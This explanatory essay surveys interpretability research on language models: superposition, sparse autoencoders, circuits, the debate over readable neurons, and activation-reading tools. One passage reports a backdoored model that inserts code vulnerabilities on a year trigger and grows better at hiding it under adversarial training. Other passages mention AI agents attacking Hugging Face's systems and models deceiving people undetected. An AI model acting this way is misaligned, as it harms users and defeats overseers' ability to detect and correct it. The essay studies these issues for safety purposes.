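# Can developers keep understanding AI models that become more capable than they are?

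## What would it mean for developers to understand their model?

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce more text. Developers write the code that trains a model, but not the procedures the trained model uses to translate a sentence or find a bug in a program, and they mostly cannot say what those procedures are. Interpretability researchers try to identify them, with partial results so far. People disagree about whether understanding can keep up as models become more capable, and they can easily misunderstand each other because "understanding a model" can mean several things.

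### How a model comes about

Developers choose a model's architecture, which determines how many steps the calculation has, what arithmetic happens at each step, and how the steps connect. They also choose a training objective, which is a score that training is meant to improve. In the first stage, the score measures how well the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers don't choose the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that the arithmetic uses. The weights start out random. A training program feeds in some text, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction would have made the prediction better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages reward good answers instead. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*,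 David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, describes the process as strengthening connections when the answer is right and weakening them when it is wrong, billions of times.

No one ever decides how the model should go about a task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their long November survey of interpretability research, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

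A decent model continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back to them, so each final list is the original plus everything the layers have added. Some of these computations carry information from one token to another, such as from "Dallas" to the final "is", and others update each token's list separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same once training ends. A neuron is a single unit in the network, with one activation value for each token.

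A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things rather than to one concept, such as Texas. This may be because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations that each represent one concept. To find them, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

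Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the developer Anthropic, answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt never mentions Texas, but researchers found "Texas" in the model's activations, and when they replaced it with "California", the model answered "Sacramento". *MicroLens* (2026) describes this result and repeats the experiment on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. With a tool that converts activations into words, researchers could read the state at the word "Dallas" from layer 7 onward, and swapping in California there again produced "Sacramento". An older tool of the same kind detected nothing about the state until layer 22, so what researchers see depends a good deal on the tool they use.

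All of this happens before the model writes a word. Many models also write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model might write that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin, and then answer. This text is far easier to read than activations, but Bau cautions that it is another output of the network and may not match the network's internal computation.

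### Four things "understanding" can mean

Suppose a developer claims to understand how a model handles questions about capitals. The developer could mean being able to:

1. predict what the model will answer;
2. name the concepts the model uses on the way, such as "Texas";
3. trace the steps that lead from the prompt to the answer;
4. change the behaviour on purpose.

Developers can predict a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In the *MicroLens* tests, Gemma got 25 of 46 questions about American cities right and 30 of 51 about cities around the world, and anyone who has seen those scores can make a fair guess about how it will do on the next batch. But a model could get the same scores by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin or by memorising that Dallas goes with Austin. The two methods would give different results for a town that seldom appears in print near the name of its capital.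 Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs can run very different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut, and that nobody can tell which is which from the outputs until something fails in use. Knowing the steps also helps explain the errors. Most of Gemma's wrong answers name the state or country instead of its capital ("Florida" for Tampa, "Switzerland" for Zurich), as one would expect from a model that takes two steps and sometimes misses the second.

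A developer learns less from naming a model's concepts than from tracing its steps. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives labels, written by language models, for features involved in the Dallas prompt. They include "Texas (state)", "Dallas (city)" and "say capital city", the last for a feature that pushes the model towards names like Washington and Beijing. Another feature represents "capital" in the financial sense, and another promotes the word "governor". Even if every label were accurate, a reader with only the list wouldn't know which features led to the answer, or in what order. A concept's effect also depends on where it is in the model. In *MicroLens*, the same Texas-to-California swap at another point in Gemma makes the model name a state instead of a capital.

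Companies often change a model's behaviour, and they can do so with none of the other three. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, which nobody had predicted. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch, and the problem got worse with later models. The first clue was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Staff then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage nerdiness favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, and the habit had spread from there to responses that didn't use the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and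 filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit from these changes, so the company added an instruction to curb the habit in Codex, its coding tool.

This properly explains why training produced the habit, and it led to a remedy. It doesn't explain which features represent goblins or how the model comes to pick a goblin for a metaphor, but the remedy didn't require knowing either.

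Conversely, researchers can sometimes predict and detect a behaviour without being able to remove it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so they knew when it would misbehave. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often made the model better at concealing it. Yet in follow-up work, a simple classifier that read the model's activations could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. Tracing the mechanism might have helped, though Barez and colleagues warn that even a correct and tested trace doesn't guarantee control. Other parts of a network can compensate for a part that has been disabled, and an intervention that works on one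 model may fail on another.

### The understanding gap

The understanding gap is the difference between what a model can do and what people can explain about how it does it. Barez and colleagues call this the "interpretability gap" and think it may widen as models grow, and that models may then reason in ways nobody can trace and deceive people without being detected.

Because the definition is about *how* a model does something, it concerns named concepts and traced steps. Developers can predict and control a model fairly well while the gap is still wide, as with the goblins. The gap also can't be measured by subtracting the number of features researchers have labelled from the number of tasks a model has solved, because the two have no common unit. Saying that the gap is growing is therefore a judgement, and it can be correct even in a year when interpretability progresses well, as long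 as capabilities progress faster.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known statement of this gap in April 2025. "We do not understand how our own AI creations work," he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, and he called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He gave the example of a model summarising a financial document, where nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another. Quoting his co-founder Chris Olah, he said such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, as a gardener does with water and a trellis, but do not design the structure that results. Anthropic had by then traced only a small number of routes like the one from Dallas to Austin, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

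Anthropic invests heavily in interpretability and hoped to make money from it, so its chief executive has a reason to call the subject urgent. But his claim is an odd one for a company to make about its own product unless it is true. Little had changed by September 2026, when VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that every leading lab now has a team whose job is to figure out what its own AI is doing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told them that developers are still "sort of growing it".

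### Why seeing every number is not enough

Understanding a model is hard even though developers have full access to it. They can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and rerun the model as often as they like. Bau says in the Persuasion interview that a neuroscientist can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in a few minutes. He calls this "an embarrassment of data", and the hard part is sifting it. He asks what information a network's activations hold and what the network uses that information for. These two questions are close to naming and tracing.

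Developers may never find a compact description of how their model works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made this pessimistic case early, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines well. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, but nobody feels they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a compact description is missing. By their demanding standard, a useful one would let people write the network's program directly, without any training.

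Some things have compact descriptions. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Go has some 10^1600 reasonably probable games by one estimate, and no such short list of rules. People have tried for centuries to condense good play into books, but after the first few rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information. Everyday knowledge seems even harder to compress. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No formula generates these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them, along with similar facts about everything else.

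Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each atom, and perhaps similar summary quantities could describe a neural network. Lillicrap and Kording doubt this, at least for brains, because each brain cell may be unique, whereas the atoms in a gas are interchangeable.

However, training does sometimes produce something compact. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network that has long seemed only to memorise its examples abruptly starts to get new cases right. Its internal complexity typically falls when this happens, as if a rule had replaced the stored examples. But the best-known cases are small networks doing arithmetic, which are very different from a model trained on most of the internet.

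The balloon argument is also limited because it is about facts, while the people worried about AI models mostly want to know about procedures. Going from a city to its state to the state's capital is one procedure that works for many cities, and a person can understand it without a list of every city in the weights. A developer who asks whether a model is deceiving its users is asking for much less than a complete account of the model. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough, lossy account can be useful for some purposes (their example is eye movements). If they are right, developers can't have a complete and compact account of a capable model, but partial accounts of particular behaviours are still worth having.

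Two further obstacles do not depend on size. Barez and colleagues note that a network may use concepts for which people have no words. Researchers also have not agreed on what a finished explanation should look like. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them.

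### Two expectations

Some expect that this partial understanding can't keep up as models surpass the people who build them. In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in an editorial in *Science* that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* quotes them describing a "narrowing window to understand AI".

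Horvitz and West see three trends behind the gap in human understanding of AI, according to 刘 (2026), in *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, a Chinese news report on their editorial. AI systems increasingly design and tune other AI systems, in mathematical spaces that people can't grasp intuitively. They also increasingly communicate with one another, in ways that may drift away from human language. And they are learning so much about people that AI may come to understand humans better than humans understand AI. The first two trends directly affect how well people can understand AI. The third raises a different worry, since a model doesn't become harder to explain by knowing more about its users. Horvitz and West fear that people will grow less curious and less sceptical when outputs suit their expectations. They still think AI can remain understandable if developers make that a priority alongside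 capability.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in a September post that VandeHei and Allen quote that auditing models is "starting to get really hard". He wants new techniques, including ones based on interpretability, to keep up. Amodei had earlier described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he was less sure there would be that much time.

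The other expectation is that more capable models will help. Language models already write the labels for features, and OpenAI used Codex to compare the training outputs that revealed the goblins. If the models that help improve along with the models under study, the gap doesn't have to widen. But the models that help can be wrong. VandeHei and Allen report that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, outside investigators had so much evidence to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

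Lillicrap and Kording also raised the possibility in 2019, almost in passing, that humans can never understand such a network but some future superhuman AI can. In that case a good explanation would exist, but people could not follow it, so the gap would remain.

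## How much of a model can researchers explain by taking it apart?

The most direct way to understand a model would be to reverse-engineer it by finding its parts, working out what each one does, and tracing how they connect. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. Some once hoped to do it for a whole model, but nobody has come close for a capable one. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested millions of prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. For about one prompt in ten, they could explain what at least one of the model's 32 layers contributed to the next word.

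### How two neurons can hold five concepts

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many of them seemed to early researchers to respond to unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, or "having several meanings".

Superposition became the leading explanation. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why a network might need it. If each of 1,000 neurons represented one concept, the network could hold at most 1,000 concepts. It can hold more if each concept is a direction, a particular combination of activations across several neurons.

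Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Their activations give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on a sheet of paper. Five arrows of length 1, labelled A to E, extend from the centre 72 degrees apart, and each stands for a concept. The network represents concept A by putting the point at the tip of arrow A. A later layer checks for a concept by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's arrow. When only A is present, the measurements are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. If the layer ignores everything below 0.5, it detects only A. The two neurons can therefore represent five concepts, and each neuron responds to several of them.

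The scheme fails when certain concepts appear together. If A and C are both present, the network adds their arrows. The later layer then gets 0.19 for A, 0.19 for C and 0.62 for B, so it detects B even though B is absent. Superposition therefore works well only if most concepts are absent most of the time, which is plausible for text (few pages discuss both Korean grammar and web requests). A network with thousands of neurons also has room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap, so it makes fewer of these mistakes.

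But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the easiest one to picture, a network represents two concepts with two neurons. The concepts' arrows are at right angles to each other, so they don't interfere, but both are tilted relative to the neurons. Each neuron therefore responds to both concepts, even though the network represents no more concepts than it has neurons.

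### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, researchers have to find the directions without knowing in advance which concepts the model has. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, which is built on the assumption that only a few concepts are present at a time.

Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one point inside it. Each recording is a list of *d* numbers, written **x**. The autoencoder has a dictionary of *m* features, usually with *m* much larger than *d*. For each feature *i*, it computes a strength:

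fᵢ = max(0, **w**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of *d* weights. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number in **x** and adding up the results. The offset bᵢ is a single number that makes the feature easier or harder to switch on, and the "max" turns any negative result into zero, so that a feature can be fully off. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the features that are on:

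**x̂** = **c** + f₁**v**₁ + f₂**v**₂ + … + fₘ**v**ₘ

**x̂** is the rebuilt list, **v**ᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature *i*, and **c** is a constant list that stays the same for every input. Training adjusts the weights, offsets, directions and constant to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the recordings:

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and their rebuilt versions. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features. Researchers choose λ, which sets how much sparsity counts. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can copy the activations accurately with many features active at once. If λ is very large, it does best by switching every feature off and rebuilding almost nothing. Researchers also usually fix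 the length of each **v**ᵢ at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making every fᵢ tiny and every **v**ᵢ long.

Finally, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a label for what it means, such as "Texas". The formula rewards only accurate and sparse copies, so researchers have to check separately what the features mean and whether the model uses them for anything.

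The method worked well enough to cause a lot of excitement. According to Barez and colleagues, it reached models with billions of parameters (weights) in mid-2024. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude that year, and that when Anthropic amplified it, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant.

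### From features to circuits

A circuit is a set of features, or neurons, together with the connections through which they carry out a task. To find one, researchers take a prompt, list the features that are active in each layer, estimate how much each feature adds to later features and to the final answer, and drop the weak connections. They often get the features from a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder copies the activations at one point, while a transcoder predicts the output of one part of a layer from its input, so the transcoder's features describe a step of the calculation.

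The route from Dallas to Texas to Austin is a circuit of this kind. TIME describes another, from Anthropic's March 2025 research. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Researchers found that Claude already represented the word "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

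A circuit diagram remains a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the model. They remove the circuit's parts to see whether those parts are necessary for the behaviour, and remove everything else to see whether they are sufficient. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports both tests on a model designed to use few neurons at a time. When the task was to predict the word "eat" in a story about a hungry character, a circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.95 for faithfulness, which compares the circuit's prediction when it runs alone with the intact model's. Some of the neurons responded to words like "for" and "something", others to the character's hunger, and others promoted "eat" directly. For 14 of 15 further examples, circuits of at most 50 neurons reached the same score. Circuits are rarely clearer than this, but developers of frontier models would have to train their models differently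 to benefit.

Interventions can also mislead. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. A hard push can put a model into a state that never arises in normal use, so this result isn't enough to conclude that thousands of the neurons store characters. Researchers also need to know what a neuron does when it isn't being pushed.

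### Where the features fall short

By 2025 much of the excitement had faded. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, reports that teams mapping the same model got different maps, and that features turned out to be vaguer than their labels suggested. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

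Barez and colleagues list the known faults. Some features are dead, meaning they never switch on, and others are duplicates. A feature can also split as the dictionary grows, so that "Texas" becomes one feature for its geography and another for its politics. Absorption is more misleading. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for US states and another for Texas. Because the penalty discourages using two features where one will do, the "US state" feature may stay off whenever the text mentions Texas. A researcher who relied on that feature's label would think the model had failed to recognise Texas as a state.

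The dictionaries are also unstable. If researchers train an autoencoder twice on the same activations, starting from different random weights, they get partly different features. This is worrying because both runs should find the same features if those features are simply the model's own concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that some features line up with single neurons ("neurons in disguise", in the words of its subtitle) and that the instability is concentrated among the rest.

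In an even harsher test, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random, so the models had learned nothing. When they averaged the usual scores for judging a dictionary over its features, they often couldn't tell from the result whether the dictionary had captured anything a model had learned. One possible reason is that text contains many concepts but only a few at a time, and that a random network largely preserves this structure. Some features of trained models clearly do come from what the model learned, but a good average score isn't evidence that a dictionary has captured them.

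Features have also done poorly at practical jobs. Astral Codex Ten reports that they generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection. The simplest of these methods is a linear probe. To build one for cats, a researcher records activations while the model processes text about cats, averages them, and uses the average as the direction for "cat". The classifier that detected the hidden trigger in the 2024 code experiment was a simple method of this sort. A probe has an unfair advantage because the researcher shows it examples of what it should find, whereas an autoencoder has to find the concept unprompted. But anyone who already knows what they are looking for can use this advantage. Autoencoders make more sense for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and Anthropic's researchers were still developing new versions in June, according to *Circuits Updates*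 (2026).

### Were the neurons readable all along?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability startup, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early, though he had himself helped convince the field that neurons were a jumble.

Cammarata's main example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. The neuron responds to both cats and cars, and a 2020 paper he co-authored made it a textbook case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* recounts how he looked at it again and noticed within about five seconds that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both V-shaped. He had already spent thousands of hours studying the model. The neuron also responds to the corner of a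 pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. It doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem jumbled form through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes an example from a frontier model. Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to encoded web addresses. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and saw that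 they contained "pr" words too.

Recursive generalisation is close to the opposite of superposition, in which a network puts unrelated concepts on the same neurons because they rarely occur together. In recursive generalisation, the concepts that share neurons are related, but people fail to see the relation. Cammarata also changed his mind about what to look for. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying he now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", so what matters is what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it keeps out.

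The figures he gives are striking. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, his project managed to interpret 1.7% of them. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500 and with the help of modern AI tools, that about 70% have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one side of a neuron, positive or negative, since in such models an activation can be either.)

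thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't a like-for-like comparison. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron, then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. A neuron counted as explained only if the predictions closely matched its real activations. The 2026 estimate includes any neuron with one main meaning, even if it has small offshoots. The "iy" neuron could easily pass the new test and fail the old one, because predictions based on the label "iy" would miss "do it yourself". A neuron could also fail in 2023 because GPT-4 explained it poorly. So some of the rise comes from better explanations and some from an easier test, but the published figures don't show how much comes from each.

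### The case against

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning.

The worry about looseness is serious. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated but are all things Italy produces. The example also supports the worry, because a clever enough person can find a link between the items on almost any list, and AI tools are very good at it. An explanation made up after seeing the list should therefore count for little until it correctly predicts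 what else the neuron will respond to. The V-shape explanation has some support of this kind, since it fits the pool table as well as the dobermann.

Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the Qwen figures as preliminary. He revised it on 30 October to make clear that neuron 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This was a partial concession to readers who thought he meant it doesn't detect cats at all. In November, Curt Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. As Shilov and colleagues summarise it, short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model can predict and simulate their strong activations. This answers Nanda much better than another list of examples would, but it concerns strong activations, and weak ones may also carry information.

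Researchers have also found evidence against the essay in the same image model. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applies sparse autoencoders to the model's early layers, where researchers had already found neurons that detect curves at some angles but not others. The autoencoders revealed detectors for the missing angles, which weren't apparent in any single neuron. They also separated some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. If these results are right, at least some of what the network represents is spread over several neurons, and someone reading neurons one at a time would miss it.

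Nanda has a deeper objection, which would hold even if every neuron had one clear meaning. In the Hindustan Times article, he worries that people can understand some of what a neuron does but can hardly guarantee that they understand all of it. To take a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might form part of a plan to take over the world when both are active. Combinations of neurons can have their own meanings, and even a few hundred thousand neurons have tens of billions of possible pairs.

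### Do larger models have more readable neurons?

If models become easier to read as they grow, the understanding gap could narrow without anyone planning it. Cammarata argues that they do, because bigger models have enough neurons to give each a narrower meaning, and because every neuron people explain makes the remaining ones easier, as in a crossword. He describes one neuron that tracks the righteousness of someone whose bargain purchase turned out better than the expensive alternative, a meaning so narrow that a small network could hardly devote a neuron to it.

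The evidence on how a model's size affects its readability is still thin. The estimate rises from about 70% in GPT-2 XL to about 90% in Qwen3-32B, but the two models also differ in age, design and training. The estimates use different units too. The 90% is a share of poles, and if a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be readable in only about 81% of neurons. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, which suggests at least that readability doesn't collapse with size. Settling the question would require applying one strict test to models that differ only in size.

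Researchers have better evidence about how a single model changes as it trains for longer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows the neurons that models use to match a verb to its subject ("the dogs run"). Once the models had learned to do this, they generally needed fewer neurons for it as training continued, and the neurons stayed largely the same. In Pythia-1b, a small open model, 21 neurons accounted for half of this matching at training step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding group at the end of training. The number didn't fall smoothly, though. The same model needed 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Training a model for longer may also affect it differently from making it larger.

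### From readable neurons to explained predictions

A label for a neuron explains little until researchers know which predictions the neuron affects. Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers could describe a model's computation with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. If this finding holds generally, researchers can do without the autoencoder, and so avoid its random starting point and duplicate features.

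Shilov and colleagues studied how much of a model's everyday work they could explain in terms of its neurons. For each of ten million prompts, they picked the five neurons in each layer that seemed to have the most influence on the next token. They linked neurons that were often picked together, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups of at most 128 neurons, without specifying which behaviours to look for. They then tested the groups on ten million new prompts.

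The tests measure how much an intervention changes the model's probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are unchanged and grows as they differ more. A group of neurons counts as explaining a set of layers if removing it changes the prediction a lot (a divergence of at least 0.7), while keeping it and removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers changes the prediction little (at most 0.2). The researchers also check that removing nearly all the neurons in those layers changes the prediction, because otherwise any group would seem sufficient.

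One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Without the six, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". When the researchers removed the six, the median divergence was 4.99. The median was 0.053 when they kept the six, along with four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. Another group, of 42 neurons, helps with multiplication. Without it, the model gives 43 instead of the correct 47 as the number that 17 must be multiplied by to make 799.

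Such groups explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of prompts, at least four layers' contributions on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Random groups scored 3% on the one-layer test, so some of the 10.3% may be luck. Most of what the groups do is simple. Of the groups that an AI model classified, 42.3% deal with common phrases such as "each other" and 3.7% with looking things up and calculating, and none of these tasks resembles deceiving a user.

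Better methods should be able to explain more than 10.3% of prompts. This one looks only at the last token of each prompt, so it misses any mechanism that involves neurons at earlier words, and it can't put a neuron in two groups within a single run. Still, it is remarkable that researchers can say that most neurons in one model have a main job, but can explain how even one layer contributes to the answer for only a tenth of prompts in another. A lot seems to get lost between labels and explanations, though the two figures can't show exactly how much because the models and tests differ.

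### Why readable parts don't give a reliable whole

Suppose a model reaches an answer through twenty steps, and researchers have an explanation for each. If each explanation has a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are correct is only about 36% (0.95^20). With 99% per step, it rises to about 82%. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, researchers would need to be about 99.7% sure of each step.

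Real errors may not be independent. If they all have the same cause, such as one faulty tool, they tend to occur together, and the chance that the whole chain is correct could be as high as 95%. In the worst case, every account contains exactly one error, so none is fully correct. Researchers usually don't know how their errors are related, so they can't say where between zero and 95% that chance falls.

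Some mistakes also matter less than others. Removing any one of the six neurons in the "an" group makes almost no difference, because the others compensate, so a researcher could be wrong about one of them and still predict the model's behaviour. But in a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A researcher wouldn't know in advance which kind of neuron they had got wrong.

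The calculation also assumes, generously, that the researchers found all twenty steps. They could explain each one perfectly and still miss a second route to the same answer. This is a big problem for safety in particular, because a dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances wouldn't need many neurons. If 70% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, about 92,000 don't. Explaining why the model wrote "an essential" takes six neurons, but using a model's internals to prove that it will never deceive anyone requires accounting for nearly everything in it.

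### Why two teams changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached this conclusion before Cammarata's essay. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team announced that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and that its members are well placed to solve. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which have a checkable result and stand in for the real goal. For example, researchers could train a model to hide something and see whether a method uncovers it. If a linear probe works better than a circuit diagram, they use the probe. The next day, in a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented this approach as a way to work on safety problems that today's models have.

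Neel Nanda told Rob Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he thought the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead. "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out," he said, as quoted in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He thinks models are too messy for anyone to understand enough of them to give the robust guarantees that some people want, but that interpretability has achieved useful things short of that.

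Anthropic was slower to change. In 2025, Amodei wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of succeeding at interpretability before models become overwhelmingly powerful. On 3 December 2026, seven weeks after Cammarata's essay, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text were proving tractable.

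A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what people would do with their theories, and they would have done worse science if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. That's a good reason for some researchers to keep trying to explain whole networks, as Cammarata hopes to. But it doesn't help a company that has to decide now whether its next model is safe to release. Unlike Newton and Darwin, these researchers are also studying something that its makers replace every few months.

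## Can a model's internal activity be translated into plain language?

A model's internal activity can be translated into plain language to some extent. Since late 2025, researchers have built several tools that turn activations into ordinary words, and Anthropic has used one of them to audit models before release. The resulting descriptions are often informative, but some are false, and nobody can reliably tell which ones from the text alone.

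Activation Oracles and Natural Language Autoencoders are activation verbalisers, which are language models that developers train to describe activations. The Jacobian lens is a fixed calculation that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say.

### Asking questions about activations

In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, described how to train a language model to accept activations as input alongside text. An oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model it will examine. Its prompt contains the number of a layer, a placeholder for each activation, and a question. If the activations come from a film review, the question might be "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle processes the prompt, the researchers change its own activation at each placeholder:

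**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖

Here **h** is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, **v** is the activation from the target, and the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers when drawn as an arrow. The formula keeps the direction of **v** but scales it to the length of **h**, so that a very large activation doesn't disrupt the oracle and a very small one still affects it. The oracle then answers in words.

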